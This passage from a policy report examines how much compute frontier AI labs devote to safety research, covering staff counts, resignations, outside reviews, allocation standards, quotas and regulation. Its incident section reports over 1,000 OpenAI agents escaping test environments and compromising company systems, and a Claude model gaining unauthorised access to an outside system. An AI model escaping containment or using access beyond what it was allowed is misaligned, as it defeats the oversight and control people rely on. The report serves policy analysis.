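| Security and protecting users' mental health count as safety | Too high as a measure of safety research |
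| The 11,000 includes people in sales, law and administration | Share too low as a measure of technical staff |

Glass.ai considered people with job titles as vague as "member of technical staff", so it could have missed safety researchers or included people who mostly do something else.

If safety staff made up 10% of the 11,000 people, there would be 1,100 of them, and Glass.ai's count of 373 would have missed about two in three. An undercount that large is possible at secretive companies. The percentage depends almost as much on which employees are included in the total. If only 4,000 of the 11,000 did technical work, for example, those 373 people would be about 9% of technical staff.

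Counting only technical safety researchers gives much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the equivalent of 30 full-time researchers at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Its author estimated some of these numbers from published research and acknowledged that they might be too low. Glass.ai's total leaves 254 people for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but most of it is probably because Glass.ai also counted people working on security, product safety and other things besides research.

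Glass.ai's figures also predate most of the staff moves Anthropic announced in 2026. Glass.ai counts security staff, so the moves announced in November alone would roughly double the figure of 119.

The headcount and Anthropic's own figures give a rough estimate of compute per person. If 6% of its research compute was worth about $14 million a week, as estimated earlier, each of the 119 people would have nearly $120,000 worth a week. That would pay for about 350 chips running day and night at $2 an hour each, or for a suite the size of the first Gemma Scope roughly every eight days. If Anthropic had three times as many safety staff, each would still have nearly 120 chips.

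That is a lot of compute for someone training probes or SAEs on small models. But the $14 million may include monitoring, and an average doesn't show who gets the chips. A few large experiments or teams of AI agents could use most of the compute while a researcher with an unpopular idea waits. Even so, the figure makes a general compute shortage at Anthropic less likely than the small headcount might suggest.

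### What staff have complained about

Leike's resignation is still the clearest public complaint about compute from a named safety leader. Most later complaints are about something else.

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The departures are easy to confirm because the people who left are named, and they include John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder. However, the count covers only the original group, so it leaves out anyone hired since. Kokotajlo also said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and that other people at OpenAI worked on the safety of current models.

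OpenAI has also closed other teams. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left to work independently and publish more freely. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of about half a dozen people. Neither team ran large experiments, so the closures are evidence about the company's priorities and staffing, but provide almost no evidence about how it allocates compute.

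**Testing time.** The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for some earlier ones. A GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

More chips can shorten some tests. An automated test that needs 10,000 chip-hours takes about four days on 100 chips and ten hours on 1,000. But a person looking for a new way to misuse a model needs time to try something, study the result and think of something else. A lab could therefore give testers all the compute they asked for but too little time.

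**Research priorities at Meta.** CNBC reported in May 2025 that Meta had given its long-standing research lab, FAIR, lower priority than the group building its generative AI products. FAIR did basic research, mostly on subjects unrelated to safety. The report supports the view that product work displaces long-term research, but it can't show how much this affected safety research.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about AI's risks, and that people focused on AGI safety were losing their influence. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, though he considered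 that communication part of his job. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years spent training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pfeiffer and Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, quote his charge that "neither company is acting responsibly". He told NPR, in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), that models were improving very quickly while nobody yet knew how to control them safely. Slower progress would give safety researchers more time even if their budget stayed the same. But Coxon's job was training models, and he didn't say in these interviews that safety teams lacked chips.

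Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news, came closer to complaining about resources. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. His job had put him in a good position to judge, but investment could mean compute, staff, time or a willingness to delay a model, and he gave no figures for any of them.

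**Culture and expertise.** David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He led the writing of its safety reports and oversaw them for 12 major launches. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, his main complaint is that the company is reactive, fixing problems after they appear. Robinson wants labs to run more like nuclear plants or airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.

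Part of his complaint is about the staff's experience rather than their number. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct".

Robinson disagrees with the usual complaint that safety research lacks resources. He said on *The Ezra Klein Show* that alignment is a science problem and that "it's not that we haven't got the resources". In his view, nobody knows how to do alignment. He wrote reports on safety and wasn't running alignment experiments, so he may not have known what each research team requested. He wants new science before labs build much more capable systems. Compute would still be useful for that, because some of the science will need large experiments.

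The table shows how well placed each named person was to know about safety compute.

| Person | Work at the company | Main complaint | Public evidence on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI | Co-led Superalignment | Compute and priorities | Direct, without figures |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Governance research | Departures and lost influence | None in Goldman's report |
| Coxon, Anthropic | Trained models | Pace | None in the interviews |
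| Benton, Anthropic | Safety team | Pace and underinvestment | A general claim |
| Robinson, OpenAI | Led safety reports | Culture and expertise | Denies that resources are alignment's main problem |

Two other people who left AI labs in early 2026 also complained about priorities. Olson reports that Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist, warned after leaving OpenAI that it was optimizing its models for engagement over users' welfare. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Sharma would have known whether his team was short of chips, but Olson quotes nothing from his note about a shortage.

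### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave can speak more freely than people who stay, and resignations over safety get more news coverage than satisfied research teams. Public accounts therefore overrepresent unhappy safety staff, and the number of resignations doesn't show how common their views are.

Silence isn't good evidence that staff are satisfied either, and OpenAI's old exit agreements are only one reason. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says that Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement. After the October firings, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about them had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Current lab employees therefore have good reason to keep disputes over chips inside the company.

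These effects don't fully explain why so few people complained about compute. People who have already resigned and accused their employer of risking human extinction have little reason not to mention a small compute budget if they think it matters. I think this is weak evidence that compute wasn't the main grievance in 2026. It is weak because most of those who spoke didn't run large safety experiments, and confidentiality rules might allow a general warning but not a budget figure.

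Favourable accounts are harder to find, especially ones that mention compute. The nearest thing for Anthropic comes from thezvi, who talked with its technical staff. His impression is that the company works hard at its safety culture and that many of the staff understand the problem better than people at other labs, though he thinks even they underestimate its difficulty. Like the criticism of OpenAI's culture, this praise of Anthropic's isn't evidence about compute.

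Google DeepMind's staff have said little publicly about their resources. The size of Gemma Scope 2 suggests that the interpretability team wasn't badly short of compute, but other safety teams at Google may have been.

A former xAI employee told The Verge in February 2026 that the company's safety organisation was dead. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the *AI Safety Index* independently reached a similar conclusion.

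### What outside reviewers found

The summer 2026 edition of the index grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts reviewed public evidence and the companies' survey answers, and the published scores are the averages of the experts' grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+ and xAI got an F. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety.

The list of indicators includes technical safety research and support for outside researchers, but not the share of compute or the number of staff devoted to safety. A company could raise its grade by publishing a better policy without giving safety research any more compute. It could also get little credit for a lot of research because the reviewers never saw it.

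The index comes closest to a finding about resources when it reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. xAI answered neither the survey nor Olson, so outsiders may have missed people who work there. But a large team would normally leave traces, such as papers, job advertisements and former members, so their absence is fairly good evidence that the team is small.

The reviewers' criticism of the leading labs is mostly about authority, which more compute wouldn't fix. They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, they couldn't tell which internal body could stop a release without executives' agreement.

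They also questioned the field's reliance on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention", and advised Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as detection. The objection is strong against a lab that finds a dangerous goal and releases the model anyway. It is a weaker reason to cut interpretability research, since developers need to check whether their preventive measures worked. The objection is about how a lab divides its safety budget, so a larger budget wouldn't resolve it.

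The index uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident and the companies' responses to it. METR's reviews of Anthropic are more recent and more detailed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, Anthropic's safety work has to improve as its models become more capable, because limited capability won't keep the risk low for long.

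This is evidence about the results of safety work. Poor results could come from too few chips, too few people, too little time or a lack of good methods, each needing a different fix. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review.

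METR had much more access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but readers can't check the reasoning themselves.

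Outside reviewers can also be short of resources. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the Hugging Face incident with limited data from OpenAI and described their review as brief. According to NPR, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because the team relied so heavily on AI to analyse the incident. OpenAI didn't bring in outside investigators for the part of the incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems.

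The incidents also give some evidence about safety operations. NPR reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped their test environments over several months. OpenAI introduced much wider monitoring only afterwards. It could have run at least some of that monitoring earlier, so the weak monitoring was partly a result of how it chose to use its compute.

Something similar happened at Anthropic on a smaller scale. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that on 9 September the company disclosed a case from January in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system. Anthropic then expanded its review to about 481 million transcripts. If these average 10,000 tokens each, a small model could read them all for about $1.2 million at the labelling prices used earlier. Even if they were ten times as long, it would cost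 $12 million, about 5% of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in an average week. A small model would miss some cases, and people would have to check the ones it flagged. Still, a shortage of compute probably doesn't explain the roughly eight months between the incident and its disclosure.

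## How much would be enough, and what could hold a lab to it?

None of the main laws or company policies on advanced AI specifies how much compute a lab must give safety research. People who have tried to define "enough" use one of three standards, which are a fixed share of spending, the point where extra compute would do as much good elsewhere, or whatever it takes to bring risk below a stated limit. For one hypothetical lab, these standards give amounts ranging from 41 to 1,200 units of compute. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a rule, but its standard is only "appropriate" resources. A lab could make a more precise promise, which California law might then require it to keep.

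### Three standards applied to one lab

The best-known proposal for a fixed share comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a statement by 25 researchers (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They called this comparable to spending on capabilities, but they didn't derive it from what the research would cost. They wanted the money to fund work including interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. The proposed share covers salaries as well as chips, because it applies to the whole research and development budget.

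The hypothetical lab from earlier uses 400 of its 1,000 units of compute for research and training. Safety experiments get 12 of those units, monitoring and behaviour training get 68, and capability research gets the other 320. If compute stands in for the whole budget, the one-third standard requires about 133 units for safety. The lab is 121 units short if only safety experiments count, and 53 short if monitoring and behaviour training count too.

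An economist would ask what the next unit of compute achieves. The lab should keep moving compute into safety while another unit does more good there than in its present use, and stop when the two are equal. Applying this requires knowing how quickly safety experiments reduce risk, which nobody does. Suppose the chance of a serious accident with the lab's next model is

p = 10% × √(12 ÷ s)

where s is the number of units used for safety experiments. At the current 12 units the chance is 10%, and quadrupling the experiments halves it. If an accident would cost the lab as much as 1,500 units of compute are worth, the next unit of experiments saves about 6 units' worth of expected losses. That gain falls to one unit's worth at about 41 units, where the chance of an accident is 5.4%. However, other people would probably bear much of the harm. If the total loss is ten times the lab's own, the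 stopping point rises to about 189.

Under a safety requirement, someone sets the acceptable risk first, and the lab then uses whatever resources it needs to meet that limit. Bengio and colleagues also support this approach. They want developers to present safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks stay within limits set by governments. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. To meet a 2% limit, the invented lab needs 300 units of safety experiments. To meet a 1% limit, it needs 1,200, which is more than its entire compute, so it would have to delay the model or make it less dangerous in some other way.

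| Standard | Safety experiments required |
|---|---|
| Equal value elsewhere, counting only the lab's losses | 41 units |
| A third of research and training | 133 units |
| Equal value elsewhere, counting ten times those losses | 189 units |
| Accident risk of at most 2% | 300 units |
| Accident risk of at most 1% | 1,200 units |

For a weaker model, the order changes. If the chance of an accident is only 0.5% at 12 units, the lab already meets the 1% limit, and counting only its own losses, it should cut its experiments to about 6 units. The one-third standard still requires 133 units.

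Each standard has a weakness. A fixed share is easy to measure, but it doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are. Comparing value at the margin takes danger into account, but a lab that makes the comparison itself has a reason to leave out other people's losses. A safety requirement addresses risk directly, but someone has to estimate that risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, current tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out.

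*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, suggests limiting each company to roughly 1% existential risk a month, on average. For three companies, that adds up to about 42% over 18 months and about 60% over 30 months, so a monthly limit means little without a limit on the number of months. The group itself calls its threshold enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

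### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

A lab can give safety research more compute by using less to serve customers or less for capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares these two options using a mathematical model of a lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. The safety share is close to the roughly 4% estimated earlier for Anthropic.

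In Gan's model, the pace of capability research grows with the square root of the compute it gets, and better models speed it up further. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to go from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of losing control of that AI. Gan took these figures from the AI Futures Project's example. Safety research in the model builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk, so it reduces risk more when done early.

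A lab can take compute for safety research from customers without delaying new capabilities. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives researchers more time to learn about safety before each one arrives. But the lab also spends longer running models that could already do harm. Some of the risk comes from each increase in capability, and a delay doesn't change that part.

Gan then limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the service they would have received during those 18 months. Under Gan's square-root formula for valuing that service, spreading the loss evenly over the period would reduce customers' share of compute from 45% to about 35% and triple safety's share to 15%. Gan's rule instead moves more of the compute early. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cut capability research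 lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

Gan had to assume how quickly safety research reduces risk in the model, and these results depend on that assumption. They are mainly useful for showing which facts matter. One is whether the lab can switch its research chips straight to serving customers once it reaches its goal. If it can, customers lose a lot of compute for every month the goal is delayed, so they lose less by giving up some compute for safety research now. If it can't, capability research should give up some compute too.

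Another is how much compute capability research already uses. Gan finds that capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute once its share passes 64%, and notes that in one lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. Anthropic's filing gives the same number, but that figure includes free access to Claude (up to 7% of the total) and safety research (about 4%). Without them, the share is about 62%, just below Gan's threshold. The accounts are too coarse to settle which source is cheaper.

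### Objections to a quota

Safety research and capability research overlap. For example, a better way to find a model's mistakes can also be a better way to train it not to make them. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture, and thinks regulators would find the two hard to separate because companies know so much more about the work. It still wants labs to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety, but would have regulators enforce publication instead of judging each project's purpose. Labs would have to publish the code and results of any research they count toward the minimum, or donate the compute to outside safety non-profits. A lab that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

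Requiring labs to publish can make the research less useful, since a lab won't run experiments on its best code if it then has to release that code. The group would let auditors approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design. It would start with a floor of about 5% of all compute, low enough to do little harm even if labs used it all for capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rules worked. Published work could still help every lab build stronger models. The group's forecasts assume that a 25% floor would advance capabilities as much as giving capability research another 5% of compute.

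A lab could also meet a quota by relabelling work it already does. The invented lab can raise its safety share from 3% to 20% of research and training by counting monitoring and behaviour training, so a 20% quota might not change its work at all. The broad list from Bengio and colleagues would make relabelling easier. Labs would have less room to do it if the list of what counts were fixed before the quota took effect. Anthropic's September figures suggest that a lab can sort its projects by a stated rule.

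Another objection is that chips are useless without people to use them. Raising the invented lab's experiments from 12 units to 133 would give each safety researcher 11 times as much compute unless the lab hired more. At Anthropic, a third of research compute would be worth about $76 million a week, or roughly $640,000 for each of the 119 safety staff in Glass.ai's count. AI agents could use a lot of that compute, but people would have to check their work, and many interpretability methods need little compute. This is a good argument for raising a quota gradually and for setting it in money, as Bengio and colleagues did, so that a lab can spend some of it on hiring. The objection is weaker against a quota that lets labs donate what they can't use, because outside researchers often lack both chips and access to large models.

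The objection labs take most seriously is that spending more on safety means falling behind. If the invented lab took the missing 121 units from capability research, that research would shrink from 320 units to 199. By Gan's square-root rule, its pace would fall by about a fifth, and a year's progress would take about 15 months. If the lab took the units from customers instead, the pace of research wouldn't change, but customers would lose a fifth of their compute.

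A delay of three months a year matters when the closest competitor is only a few months behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues more generally that if one developer stops to add protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

That is a strong reason not to expect one lab to triple its safety budget alone, but it doesn't count against a rule that covers all of them. Foreign competitors are a harder problem for such a rule. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are about four to eight months behind, and that they would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of their progress depends on learning from American models. A rule that slowed every American lab by a fifth would reduce that lead slowly, and the government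 could relax it if Chinese developers came close to catching up.

### Slowing capability research instead

Some people think the pace of capability research matters more than safety's share of compute. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The AI Futures Project had gone further that month, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that getting the benefits of AI requires avoiding the risks.

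Besides the 25% for safety, the group would require labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, leaving at most 5% for everything else. In the invented lab, capability research would fall from 320 units to 50 or fewer. By the square-root rule, it would run at about 40% of its former pace, or 56% if the safety research helped as much as the group assumes. Safety would get five sixths of all research compute, far more than Bengio and colleagues asked for, but most of the slowdown would come from the minimum for customers.

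The best argument for slowing down is that some safety work, like manual testing, needs time more than chips, and a larger budget helps little if a more dangerous model arrives first. Robinson's view that alignment lacks science, not resources, also supports slowing down. Gan's model supports it in part, since slowing capability research becomes a better use of the same sacrifice if a lot of safety progress happens without dedicated compute.

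The Institute for Progress, a technology policy think tank, warns that slowing AI could also delay new medicines and economic growth. In Gan's main case, slowing capability research adds less than a percentage point of safety once customers have given up some compute. But that result depends on the limit set on customers' losses. When the limit is three times as high, capability research becomes a better source of compute than customers, whatever happens to the chips afterwards.

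AI Futures Project also criticises its own fixed shares. They add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the group thinks time is worth most later, when the risks are greater and the models can help with safety research. It would therefore prefer a limit on risk, if assessors could be trusted to resist pressure from the companies. It concedes that such a limit might do little for long-term alignment research, because a company could comply by keeping its near-term risk low.

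### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and the Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can show that it complies in other ways, and the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

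In Measure 8.2 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission), signatories promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risks. These resources must include staff, money, information and compute, and they must be appropriate to the risks. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the intended purpose, so the Code uses the requirement standard and does not set a share.

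An appendix sets more specific requirements for the teams that test models. They must have adequate compute budgets, with enough for long, repeated and simultaneous runs, as well as adequate staff, engineering support and access to a model's activations where the test calls for it. Outside evaluators must also get adequate resources. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. This is the closest the Code comes to specifying an amount of resources, and it addresses the complaint that OpenAI gave testers only days.

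These duties cover how a company assesses and manages its own models. A lab could meet them with good tests and monitors while doing little research into how models work. But if its risk assessment depended on detecting hidden goals, a regulator could reasonably ask whether the lab had funded the interpretability work needed to do that.

The EU's AI Office would start its checks with documents. On request, signatories must show it their processes and key decisions on systemic risk, which could include decisions about compute. The Code doesn't require logs of chip use. The experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and hiring faster, because they doubted it could do its job otherwise.

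The Code also gives examples of a healthy risk culture. Staff should be comfortable raising concerns, and the company shouldn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. An employee who thought a shortage of compute had made a risk assessment unreliable would have a good claim to that protection, but one who only wanted a larger research budget would not.

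### Anthropic's own policy

Under the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One purpose of the roadmap is to create "a forcing function" for work that is otherwise hard to prioritise and resource. Anthropic admits in the same passage that such work can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

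The goals aren't hard commitments, and Anthropic can change them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. It also promises to report on its progress. A published goal helps a safety team argue for chips, because executives who refuse may have to explain a missed goal later. But the company chooses the goals, so it can avoid embarrassment by choosing easy ones.

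There is some evidence that the mechanism is operating. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had launched its "moonshot" security research projects, one of its first roadmap goals, and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones. How much compute or staff the projects received isn't public.

The policy also makes a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry it out, but gives no test of what is sufficient. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but the review doesn't cover results. Staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns.

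Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise is weaker when competitors are close. GovAI, an AI governance research group, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

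### California and Congress

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places stricter duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they make sure people inside the company follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law sets no minimum for safety compute, staff or spending.

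It could still make a voluntary promise enforceable. A large developer has to comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If a lab wrote a minimum safety share into its framework, breaking the promise would probably break the law, and violations carry civil penalties. The lab could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would discourage labs from quietly changing the promise, and perhaps also from making it at all.

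SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report violations or dangers to public safety from catastrophic risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). A shortage of chips is not in itself a violation or such a danger, but if a company's framework sets a minimum share of compute for safety research, an employee who reports that the company has missed it could be reporting a violation. The law also sets up a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers, but doesn't reserve it for safety work.

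Congress has several bills before it. Institute for Progress summarises three that bear on models used inside companies:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to explain how they review risk before using a model internally, send the Department of Commerce confidential risk summaries, and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require reports on internal models that can substantially speed up AI research.
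- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations or dangers to the public.

None of the FRONTIER Act provisions it describes requires companies to set aside a share of compute for safety, although the Act contains others that it doesn't discuss. Requiring incident reports could help indirectly, since a company that had to describe an incident to the government within three days would have more reason to pay for monitoring.

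### Moving resources after a threshold

The Institute for Progress proposes that the government and the labs first work out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level of capability or speed. A lab that passed such a threshold would face incentives to move chips and people out of that research and into making AI research safer, strengthening society's defences, or serving customers and building new applications.

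The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI, would prepare for this. Its guidelines would cover how companies should divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The think tank doesn't want the government to order any such move now, and it wouldn't ask companies to commit to the guidelines in advance.

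This rule avoids the main fault of a fixed quota, because a lab with harmless models gives up nothing. People who disagree about the danger could still agree on it, since those who expect no explosion in capabilities expect the rule never to take effect. The shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, adds that any measure should avoid putting more cautious labs at a disadvantage.

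But the proposal leaves out the thresholds, incentives and amounts, which are the hard parts. It may also take effect too late. A lab that waits for a threshold before funding safety research will need results immediately, and in Gan's model early work is better because it lowers the risk of everything that follows. A lab can reassign chips in days, but new researchers need months to become useful.

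Labs and CAISI could act on two smaller recommendations immediately. Labs would publish how they divide their compute among training, other research and serving customers, although the think tank opposes requiring this by law. CAISI could also subsidise compute for alignment teams. It would need a much larger budget to make a difference at the biggest labs, because the $84 million a year that the think tank recommends for the whole agency would pay for about six weeks of Anthropic's estimated safety compute.

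### A promise that outsiders could check

OpenAI's promise of 20% left room for several readings. A lab that wanted to avoid this would have to specify five things.

| Part of the promise | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Chip-hours used by safety research, adjusted for each chip's speed | Counting old chips as if they were new |
| Denominator | All adjusted chip-hours for research and training in the same quarter | A fixed amount that shrinks as a share while the company grows |
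| Period | Every quarter for three years | Leaving most of the compute to the last year |
| What counts | A published list, with monitoring and behaviour training reported separately | Relabelling existing work |
| Auditor | An outside evaluator with usage logs and the right to publish the result | A claim that nobody can test |

Suppose the invented lab promises 10% on these terms. If its research and training stay at 400 units a year, it must give safety research 10 units a quarter, up from the 3 it gives now. If research and training double, it must give 20 a quarter.

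The auditor would first check the lab's figure for total compute, because a lab can raise its percentage by leaving some out. The logs should match bills from cloud providers and records from the lab's own data centres. The auditor would then check how the lab categorised its projects. A few large projects usually account for much of the compute, so the auditor should examine all of those and a random sample of the rest. If it checks 60 of the smaller projects and finds none in the wrong category, it can be about 95% confident that the lab has misclassified fewer than 5% of the smaller projects.

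Labs need a rule, set in advance, for counting projects that mix safety and capability research. Anthropic's practice of counting evenly mixed work as capability research is simple and hard to abuse. It would also leave some valuable safety research out of the safety total, so a lab that adopts it should promise safety a lower percentage of compute than a lab with a more generous rule.

A lab could meet a target for chips in use by running pointless experiments at the end of a quarter, or a target for chips set aside by leaving them idle. Publishing both numbers would expose either problem. Publishing how much compute safety teams requested and how much the lab refused would also help. A team that gets everything it asks for with 5% of the lab's compute probably isn't short of chips, while a team with 15% and a long queue of good experiments may be. Teams might inflate their requests once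 these figures became public, so the auditor would also need to read a sample of the requests.

Two labs have now offered the access this requires. Anthropic has promised to embed outside evaluators, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Neither commitment, as reported there, mentions compute logs. AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive internal access could enforce compute floors within the United States, and that employee interviews might be enough if penalties for cheating were harsh.

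The promise should also include a consequence for falling short. A simple rule would add the shortfall to the amount due the next quarter and bar the lab from starting a larger training run until it has caught up. If the invented lab delivered 7 of its 10 units, it would have to deliver 13 the next quarter. The people who wanted the next model would then have a reason to make sure the safety team got all 13.
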